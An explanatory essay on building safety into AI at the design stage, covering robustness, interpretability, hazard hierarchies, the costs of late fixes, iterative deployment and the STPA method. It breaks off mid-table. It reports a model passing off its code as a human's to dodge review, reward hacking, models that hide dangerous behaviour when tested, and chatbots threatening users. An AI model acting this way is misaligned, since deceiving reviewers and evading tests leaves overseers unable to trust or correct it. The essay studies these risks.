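# Building safety into advanced AI at the design stage: transparency, robustness testing and explainability

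## What it means to address safety at the design stage

Addressing an AI system's safety at the design stage means looking for ways it could cause harm, and acting on them, before anyone puts it to real use. The design stage covers all the work before then: deciding the system's purpose, gathering the data it will learn from, choosing its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), training it and testing it. The alternative is to release a system, watch what goes wrong and fix it. In practice, developers do both, and experts disagree about how much developers can usefully settle in advance.

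Older branches of engineering treat safety as an ordinary part of design. A firm that builds a bridge does not leave keeping it up to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", as the careers organization 80,000 Hours put it in 2019, introducing an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of the AI company DeepMind. *Our approach to safety*, a statement by another AI company, Imbue, extends the comparison to planes, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but notes that engineers can make these safe from the ground up because they understand the principles behind every component. Nobody yet has a comparably strong theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in which a network of simple units learns from examples.

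### The life of an AI system

For example, in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and operate software) in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with them covers most stages of the model's development up to release.

A developer starts by deciding what the system is for, which already involves some large safety decisions. One is how much the system may do on its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a program that only makes recommendations has limited room to cause harm, whereas people may be unable to correct one that directly controls an industrial process. Another decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Nobody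 can recall published weights, and users can strip safeguards from them more easily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

For training data, Anthropic used material from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then cleaned and filtered it. Filtering can directly improve safety. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want developers to share filters that keep weapons-relevant text and child sexual abuse material out of training. For models with public weights, they consider careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

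Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches the model to predict text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The developer has made most of the relevant choices before this phase begins, but can save and examine copies of the model, called snapshots, during it.

A pretrained model can continue text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers make it one through further training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL environment, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers address safety here by deciding what to reward. Anthropic's stated goal for this phase was an assistant whose behavior matches the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

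Then people test the result. Tests of Mythos 5 covered areas including help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers, and reckless behavior during assigned work. Good results are weaker evidence than they seem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

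A developer's staff often start using a model before the public does. This internal deployment makes it unclear when the design stage ends, because the model is doing real work while the developer is still deciding whether to release it. Anthropic collected informal reports from pilot use and monitored that use with automated tools. The shortcomings it lists for Mythos 5 include a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

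At release, the developer decides which users get which version of a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It gave a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks those safeguards.

Once a system is in operation, fixes become more awkward. Anthropic found that one of its models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. The company largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions its chat service gives the model, and left the correction in training to future releases. A developer that finds a fault late can change the instructions in an afternoon, but changing what the model has learned takes more training.

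### Choosing the training, discovering the behavior

The word "design" suggests more control than developers of trained systems have. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky explain the difference using machines such as a nuclear reactor and a toaster. Nuclear engineers anticipate specific failures, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and build the reactor so that none of them becomes a catastrophe. A toaster's designer plans for bread but not for cloth, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire.

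Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, already falls outside this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many positions, and a machine that only repeated their moves would have played no better than they did. So they gave up the ability to predict particular moves but kept a well-founded confidence that the moves would tend toward a win.

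*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that ordinary software safety methods assume humans wrote the rules that control a program's behavior. In a deep-learning system, the training process produces those rules and stores them in weights that people cannot read directly. Anthropic researcher Josh Batson describes the models as grown rather than built, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

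Even choosing the training data gives developers less control than one might expect. Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, and may filter out answers they dislike. In experiments described in Scientific American, a "student" model trained this way still picked up unrelated traits of its "teacher", such as a favorite animal.

A developer chooses data, an objective and an architecture, trains the system, examines the result, and repeats the process. This affects how much anyone can promise about the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out the classical position in safety engineering that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, as well as testing. Engineers have that understanding of a bridge before they build it, whereas AI developers build a system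 first and try to understand it afterward. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading AI lab had a team whose mission was to figure out what the lab's own AI was doing.

### Four terms and one rejected mortgage

Much of the work on design-stage safety concerns four properties with similar-sounding names. An invented case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter helps distinguish them. A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When investigators test the algorithm with equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Suppose it does this because it counts a former address in a poor neighborhood against people.

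Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or circumstances differ from those it was trained on. To test it, a tester could take one loan application, change only the applicant's former address and run it again. If the decision changes, the system has a fault, though the tester may not know what caused it. The same fault could appear when the bank opens branches in another region, where addresses may not predict unpaid loans as they did in the training data. This difference between training data and the data a system encounters in use is called a distribution shift.

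Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable account of why a system produced a given output. Here, the account might be that the applicant's former address weighed most heavily in the rejection. If that explanation is accurate, the applicant can contest the reason and the bank can investigate it.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and people can read the workings of an interpretable model directly. If the bank had used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of simple questions, an auditor could have found the question about addresses and seen every applicant it affected. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that finding the reason for a decision might be nearly impossible with a complicated neural network.

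Transparency, the broadest of the four terms, is how far people can see how a system was built, how it works and how it was tested. The bank's records might show that the training data included former addresses and that nobody compared approval rates by race before launch. An outsider with those records could suspect the fault without examining the algorithm. Writers use these terms inconsistently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, call the decision tree "transparent", where many researchers would now say "interpretable".

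*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop held that year, gives a model that reaches a correct prediction for the wrong reasons as an example of something people should consider unsafe. By that standard, an algorithm that correctly predicts which loans will go unpaid could still be unsafe.

### The order of preference

Safety engineers have a settled ranking of the options for dealing with a fault once they find it. One well-known version is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard MIL-STD-882E. It concerns hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm under certain conditions in the world. Engineers should remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise work down a list of measures from most to least effective. The examples below illustrate these measures for a machine with a flammable coolant and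 a language model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Measure, most effective first | Machine with a flammable coolant | Language model with dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | Use a coolant that cannot burn | Keep the relevant texts out of the training data |
| Alter the design so that harm is rarer or milder | Use less coolant | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
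| Add guards | Fit a valve that shuts off a leak | Put a separate program in front of the model to block such requests |
| Warn people | Fit a leak alarm | Alert staff to suspicious use |
| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Post instructions and issue gloves | Publish a usage policy and vet customers |

The standard grades the probability of an accident from "frequent" down to "eliminated". The measures at the bottom of the list, such as training, warnings and protective equipment, can never justify a grade of "eliminated". Where an accident could kill or seriously injure people, engineers should avoid relying on signs and procedures alone.

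The top of the list fits AI less well. Replacing a coolant is certain to remove the fire hazard, whereas filtering training data reduces a model's dangerous knowledge without letting developers confirm that it is gone. Sometimes developers also want to keep the hazardous ability. Mythos 5 is good at finding ways to break into software, and Anthropic's partners use it to defend software. Anthropic therefore added a guard to the public version. Classifiers, programs trained to recognize certain kinds of content, watch for cybersecurity topics, and when one triggers, the older and weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic judges these safeguards extremely difficult, "though not impossible", to break. They count as the third measure on the standard's list, and they leave the hazard in place.

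Developers try to compensate for the weakness of single safeguards by layering them, a strategy known as defense in depth. Combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring protects against misuse better than any one of them alone, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### How the idea entered AI

People have worried that designers might lose control of learning machines for about as long as such machines have existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based this worry on checkers programs that reweighed their strategy in light of past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. In his view, such techniques take away the designer's understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches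 its conclusions. The machines' speed made this dangerous, since a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine is running, they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

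Wiener had already made the case for acting at the design stage, but he gave little guidance on how to do it. Half a century later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky named properties to aim for. They wrote that an algorithm taking over a social function should be open to inspection and predictable to the people it governs, much as judges follow precedent so that others can plan. It should also withstand manipulation. A luggage scanner, for example, is little use if placing an odd shape next to a pistol stops the scanner from recognizing the pistol. They observed that machine-learning journals seldom discussed such criteria.

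*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject closer to the laboratory. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI and two universities, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and they sorted the causes by where in the design process things go wrong. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot:

- The designer may specify the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, or it switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. The latter is reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the intended task.
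- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot cannot ask about every stray object whether someone still wants it.
- The objective may be right and the learning may go wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or it carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Better instructions are not enough, as the vase example shows. A designer can penalize breaking the vase, but an office holds countless other things the robot could damage. A more general remedy would penalize any change to the room by subtracting from the robot's reward the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state $s_i$ and its initial state $s_0$. The robot would then try to prevent all changes, including those people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have turned out had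 the robot stayed passive. But a robot that goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as starting points for research and did not claim to have a solution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems with real incidents to look for aspects that such frameworks leave out.

In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed a simpler framework that divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini presented it in the opening post of the team's new blog, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers want. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling a system in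 operation. The framework gave researchers a simple definition of a fault. DeepMind (2019) described a bug as any behavior inconsistent with the specification, and proposed checking trained systems against a list of desired properties as well as the usual test data.

Bengio and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still describe the development of a trustworthy system in these terms. Developers specify the system, design and implement it, and then verify that it works as specified. Control after deployment is a separate area. In 2026 they added a fourth area, society's ability to absorb failures, because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many of those incidents.

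## Why act before deployment, and the case for learning from use

People who want developers to deal with faults before release usually argue that repairs may cost more later, that some decisions cannot be reversed, or that some failures may leave nobody able to try again. These arguments rest on different evidence and call for different amounts of early work. Someone who thinks late repairs cost little, for example, could still object to publishing a model's weights.

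Other people doubt that developers can foresee most faults. They expect to learn more from cautious use than from planning, and some think the most important safeguards lie outside the AI system.

### The cost of late repairs

The claim about cost comes from ordinary software. In 1976 the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that an error costs more to fix the longer it stays in a program. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains a chart of this effect that other writers have copied ever since. It plots the relative cost of fixing an error in each phase of a project, from requirements (deciding what the program must do) through design, coding and testing to operation. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the program reaches its users, while for small projects it rises less steeply.

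The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. If someone changes one sentence in the requirements, programmers may have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and part of the manual.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the "delayed issue effect", the claim that errors become harder to fix the longer they are left. They first looked for existing evidence and found surprisingly little. Nearly every source they traced led back to Boehm's book or related work, which used data from a few large companies in the 1970s. One published table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used real project data, and several were made-up examples. Engineers at IBM and Toshiba had reported that errors in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not provide the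 underlying data, so nobody can check those ratios.

Menzies and colleagues then analyzed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each error, the developers had logged the phases in which it was introduced and removed, and the time they spent finding, fixing and checking it. If Boehm's curve held, errors introduced in the same phase should have taken far longer to fix in later phases. The table gives the median times in minutes.

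| Phase in which the error arose | Fixed at the first review | Fixed when combining parts of the program | Fixed when testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of these differences are small, and none is statistically significant. Only one comparison in the study was significant. Errors from the planning phase took a median of 8 minutes to fix in an early review and 24 minutes when programmers tested individual pieces of code. That is a threefold increase, and no other median rose by more.

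The study has several limits, most of which Menzies and colleagues point out. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a way of managing work that aims to reduce risk early, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. Most of the projects produced ordinary commercial software, with a median team of six people working for two months. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, and the analysis did not separate serious errors from trivial ones.

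The logs also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older reports showed costs rising steeply well before then, so a large effect should have appeared in the logs too. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Boehm's curve as a general law. But the argument for acting before deployment depends on what repairs cost after release, and much of the evidence on that is still ratios that nobody can check.

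Menzies and colleagues suspect that the effect may survive in very large systems and in basic architecture. The designers of an aircraft carrier cannot easily change its layout late on, but programmers can still revise the software for its radar displays. Some parts of a trained model may likewise be easier to change late than others. Developers can rewrite a model's instructions quickly, as Anthropic did for conversations about self-harm, but retraining takes longer. A developer that wanted to remove a topic from the pretraining data after pretraining would have to repeat that phase or accept a partial remedy. Experiments on the timing of safety measures within pretraining, covered in a later section, test this more directly than evidence from ordinary software does.

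Another popular figure is the share of safety-related design decisions made early in development. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent much of her career on methods for designing safety into complex systems. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) wrote that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while working out the concept, requirements and architecture. She gave no source. In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) gave a defense community estimate of 70 to 80 percent, citing a 1984 report on aircraft by Frola and Miller of the Logistics Management Institute. Their slides from the same year, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, cited the same report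 for a figure of 80 percent.

The figure seems to come from a forty-year-old estimate about military aircraft, and it has changed since then. It may still be roughly right, but it is an estimate of how many decisions are made early, when engineers may not know enough to make them well.

Fleming and Leveson's explanation of why safety is expensive seems more useful than the number. Engineers often consider safety only after they have settled the main design. By then they can do little except add backup parts or oversized margins. These are expensive, so the engineers conclude that safety itself is expensive.

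### Decisions that are hard to take back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible decision in AI. A developer can also lose control of weights without deciding to publish them. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta's language model LLaMA, which became widely available through a release Meta did not intend. The Centre adds that removing a model's safeguards through further training can cost as little as $200.

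The Centre takes one of the strongest positions in favour of acting early. It concludes that tests before release come too late for the most dangerous systems. Once such a model exists, someone could steal it or release it by accident, even if the developer has decided never to deploy it. The Centre therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to require guarantees of safety before development starts.

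Irreversibility is a strong reason for developers to be very careful about publishing weights and to protect the weights they keep. It is a much weaker reason to settle every question about a chatbot's behavior before deployment, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, retrain it or restrict who uses it. Most faults in such a model are therefore not permanent, though the harm they have already done may be.

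Other decisions gradually become harder to reverse as people build on them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives an example from computer security in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which people used to check that nobody had altered the file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Barak also points out that finding flaws in software would help much less if engineers had not already built ways to send secure updates to people's devices. He expects a similar problem with AI, where future safety research may produce good ideas that nobody can use because developers failed to collect the data or build the monitoring systems they require.

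In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Leveson may be right that engineers make most safety decisions early, but according to Collingridge that is when they know least about the consequences. People who would rather wait for evidence may get it only when it has become hard to act on.

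Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct if they turn out to be wrong. A developer that follows this advice does not have to predict every fault. It can keep the weights private at first, start with a small group of users and keep the ability to withdraw the model. The developer makes these decisions at the design stage so that it can learn from the model's use later.

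### Failures with no second attempt

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 through a mistake that nobody had a chance to correct. Leveson explains the accident in slides titled *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*. The lander's software was supposed to shut off the descent engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. But the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent, and the software requirements did not mention this. The software was not meant to be running then, but engineers had decided to start it early to even out the processor's load. It registered a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 meters above the surface.

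Every component worked as its designers had specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Engineers could have corrected the requirement fairly easily before launch, but they could do nothing after the engines stopped. The lander also shows that early work can miss faults, since its builders planned knowing they had one attempt and still missed this one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that researchers can learn from failures in weaker AI systems because people survive those failures and can correct the systems. If an AI capable of overpowering humanity has the wrong goals, however, nobody will be able to fix it and try again. The methods for making such an AI safe must therefore work on the first critical try, even though researchers could only test them on weaker systems. Yudkowsky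 and Soares do not think anyone is close to having such methods, and they want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

Barak rejects much of this view. He expects AI to improve continuously and unevenly, with no single moment at which it becomes generally intelligent. He also expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, which would let developers test safety methods on today's models and apply the lessons to later ones. He argues that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals.

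The disagreement is largely about whether failures in weaker systems are good evidence about stronger ones. Gradual progress supports Barak's case but does not settle it, because a system could gain abilities gradually and still reach a point at which people can no longer correct it. The Centre for Future Generations adds that a sufficiently capable model may recognize when people are testing it and hide dangerous behavior, and the Centre cites early signs of such recognition. If that happened, a long record of good test results might mislead developers when they relied on it most.

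### Trial and error

The classic defense of learning from mistakes is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He argued that forbidding anything new until it has been shown to be safe could make people less safe, because it also keeps out new things that would reduce existing dangers. For example, if a regulator delays a drug until it is certain that the drug has no side effects, patients may die of the disease in the meantime.

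Wildavsky preferred many small trials, in which the errors also stay small and people can learn from them. He contrasted *anticipation*, preventing particular dangers before they occur, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with and recover from dangers that nobody predicted. He still thought anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger fairly well and know what to do about it. But preparing for every conceivable danger would use up resources that people will need for the ones that occur.

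The history of safety engineering partly supports him, because the discipline of anticipating accidents grew out of expensive trial and error. Leveson reports that the US Air Force put 71 Atlas F missiles into service and that, within eighteen months, four had blown up in their silos during testing. Investigators traced a large share of the early missile losses to problems in design, operations and management. Engineers developed system safety in response, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system safety program.

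Leveson agrees that learning from experience is essential, and notes that codes of practice contain knowledge engineers gained from earlier mistakes. But she objects that technology can now change too fast for such experience to build up. Barak makes a similar point about commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights. Airlines and regulators took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometer about a hundredfold, while Barak thinks AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Aviation also has a simple measure of success, since everyone can see whether a plane has landed safely, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in about as many ways as people can.

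OpenAI made trial and error its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version and watching for misuse before it published larger ones. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems would be safer than one sudden release. People would have time to understand and adapt to the technology, and OpenAI could correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low.

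Early chatbots provide evidence for both sides. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public release, despite earlier testing, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The Centre concludes that developers cannot rely on pre-release tests and that governments should step in earlier. A supporter of iterative deployment could answer that release is necessary because users found faults that the testers had missed. Both companies could also change their systems afterward. The case for iterative deployment is weaker when the harm is hard to notice, when the next model differs a lot from the last one, or when competition leaves no time to act on what users have found.

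Trial and error can also be unfair, because the people harmed by the errors may never have agreed to the trial. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian on a public road. According to the Centre, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried the car would look overcautious next to its competitors.

### Safeguards outside the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason to putting so much effort into the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they argue that whether a model's output is harmful depends mostly on how people use it, and the model often has no information about that use. For example, an email that asks an employee to open an attachment because a deadline is approaching could be an ordinary message or a phishing attack, depending on what is in the attachment. The model writes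 the email without access to the attachment, so a developer who wanted it to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory work, so a model could reliably refuse to help only by refusing to help with all bioengineering. A model that never produced a false statement could still help a propagandist, who can add misleading context to accurate news summaries. They therefore want most defenses against misuse placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

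Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who works on AI, gave such exceptions more weight in a reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket rules don't help.

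Leveson would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety depends on context. She writes that engineers cannot meaningfully call a spacecraft's valve safe without knowing how it interacts with the rest of the spacecraft. Unlike them, she concludes that engineers should therefore analyze the whole system from the start, including its users and environment. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is thus strong against relying on a model's refusals but weaker against early planning, which could include the email scanner.

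Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment of how much a model adds to existing dangers may also need updating as models improve. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated discovery of software flaws. The hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 suggest that an open model with similar abilities would add more risk. But Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 for defense, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that defenders should have access to the same abilities as attackers.

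The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. Institutions would then have time to adapt, and policies that build resilience would make more sense than attempts to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. Barak, by contrast, expects AI capabilities to advance much faster than institutions can respond.

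Still, Barak shares their doubts about refusals. He thinks detection matters more than prevention, and quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that a house is safe from burglars because of its alarm, not its lock. Suppose 90 percent of the people who ask a certain biology question have good intentions and 10 percent do not. A model that must either refuse or answer them all will fail the majority or help the rest. A monitoring system can flag the question without refusing it, so that investigators can look at the user's other activity. Attackers need to get past refusals only once, but to evade good monitoring they must avoid notice with every question.

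Detection works only if someone can respond before the harm is done, and monitoring on a company's servers cannot cover a model that people run on their own computers. Monitoring also threatens privacy, as Barak acknowledges. It still requires early work, because developers have to decide what the monitors should flag, build them, and make them hard to fool. Barak himself wants safety built in at every stage, from training to monitoring.

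### The argument that safety measures backfire

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety* and ask whether safety measures might make an eventual disaster worse. Their main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a likely death.

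The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure, because they delay that failure while AI keeps improving.
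4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and do not apply it to safety in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

An optimist can deny the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They also think precise control is harder to achieve than destruction, since each further step toward perfect safety requires more precision, while a powerful system can do great damage without any.

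Another objection to the second premise is that some measures could limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these measures can fail too, and that they may spread out the dates on which a disaster could occur. If damage grows at an increasing rate over time, a wider spread raises the expected damage even when the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the expected damage is $(4 + 64)/2 = 34$.

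The most promising objection, to my mind's eye of the argument's structure, concerns its focus on the *first* failure.

Cappelen and colleagues themselves give a good example of the problem. In it, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will be much bigger. They should obviously still save the village, because the total harm matters, not the size of the first disaster.

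Cappelen and colleagues accept this verdict but doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be certain that later AI disasters are inevitable, and a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They also consider the reply that a more serious first failure would teach people more. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse for the same reason, and that institutions apply lessons slowly. The first part of this answer holds only if climbers do not improve between climbs, which is the point in dispute.

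The argument also fits some safety measures much better than others. Chalk helps a climber get higher without softening her fall, much like a safeguard that makes a model look safe enough to scale up but does nothing to limit the damage if it fails. Deciding not to build a dangerous model, or not to publish its weights, does not enable further scaling in this way. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber could grab them as she fell.

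### A worked comparison

A simple calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Let $C$ be the cost of acting early, $p$ the probability that the fault would otherwise occur, $R$ the cost of repairing it later, and $H$ the harm it does in the meantime. If early action reliably prevents the fault, it pays when

$$C < p\,(R + H).$$

Early action is often not fully reliable. If it prevents the fault only a fraction $e$ of the time, the right-hand side becomes $e\,p\,(R + H)$.

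Suppose acting early costs $50,000 and the fault has a 10 percent chance of occurring. The amounts below are invented, but the first two rows use the largest median increase Menzies and colleagues found and the hundredfold increase on Boehm's chart.

| Assumptions | Expected loss avoided by acting early | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Late repair costs 3 times as much ($150,000); no harm | $15,000 | Wait |
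| Late repair costs 100 times as much ($5 million); no harm | $500,000 | Act early |
| Repair costs $150,000; harm of $1 million | $115,000 | Act early |
| The same, but the fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring | $11,500 | Wait |
| Repair costs $150,000; harm of $1 million; early action works 30 percent of the time | $34,500 | Wait |
| Repair costs $150,000; monitoring limits the harm to $100,000 | $25,000 | Wait |
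| Published weights, so no repair is possible; harm of $10 million; early action works 30 percent of the time | $300,000 | Act early |

When a fault does no harm before its repair, acting early saves money only if the late repair costs more than $1/p$ times as much as the early action, where $p$ is the chance of the fault. With a 10 percent chance, that means more than 10 times as much. The dispute over Boehm's curve therefore matters much more for harmless faults than for dangerous ones, where the harm $H$ is far larger than the repair cost $R$.

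Wildavsky and Collingridge would question whether anyone knows $p$ early enough to use the formula. Wildavsky would also add the lost benefits of a delayed product to $C$. If the delay cost another $100,000, waiting would be cheaper in the third row as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think $e$ is low when developers try to prevent misuse by changing the model. Barak hopes to reduce $H$ through detection, though the cost of monitoring should also be counted. Cappelen and colleagues worry that preventing one fault increases the harm from the next, an effect the formula leaves out.

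For Yudkowsky and Soares, $H$ includes everyone's death, so even a small $p$ would justify an enormous $C$. Their critics mostly dispute the probability, or doubt that work done before anyone has seen such a system would have much chance of preventing the disaster.

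## Finding hazards before there is a model to test

People have to think of a fault before they can weigh the effort of preventing it. Before training there is no model to test, but there is usually a plan for who will use the system, what information it will receive and what people will do with its output. Safety engineers can search this plan for hazards using methods older than today's AI.

One of the most influential methods for finding hazards is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, and an accident can happen when they fail to. This can happen even if nothing has broken, as with the Mars Polar Lander. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

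### A triage model on paper

An invented example helps to explain the four steps of STPA. A hospital wants a model to advise emergency staff on which patients can wait, but nobody has trained it yet. A nurse will enter each patient's complaint and measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The model will recommend "see now" or "can wait", and the nurse will decide.

Analysts begin by naming the losses, the outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. The main one here is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to this loss:

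- **Untreated emergency:** a patient who needs urgent treatment is waiting for it.
- **Blind priority:** a patient's place in the queue rests on too little information.
- **Stale priority:** a patient's place in the queue no longer matches their condition.

None of these hazards includes a cause, such as a faulty sensor or a wrong prediction. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes out at this point, because naming one makes it easy to overlook the others. A hazard also does not always lead to harm. On a quiet night, staff may reach the untreated emergency within minutes. But the hospital cannot control how many people fall ill, so the analysts assume a crowded night.

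The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the nurses, the nurses decide the order of treatment, and the model sends the nurses recommendations based on the patients' measurements. Each acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong, and the nurses' picture includes a belief about how reliable the model is.

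Sometimes a flaw is visible in the drawing alone. In this plan, nurses measure each patient only once, on arrival, so if a patient gets worse in the waiting room, neither the nurse nor the model receives new information.

In the third step, analysts look for circumstances in which each instruction in the diagram would create a hazard. STPA has four standard kinds of these "unsafe control actions". The table applies them to the recommendation "can wait".

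| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
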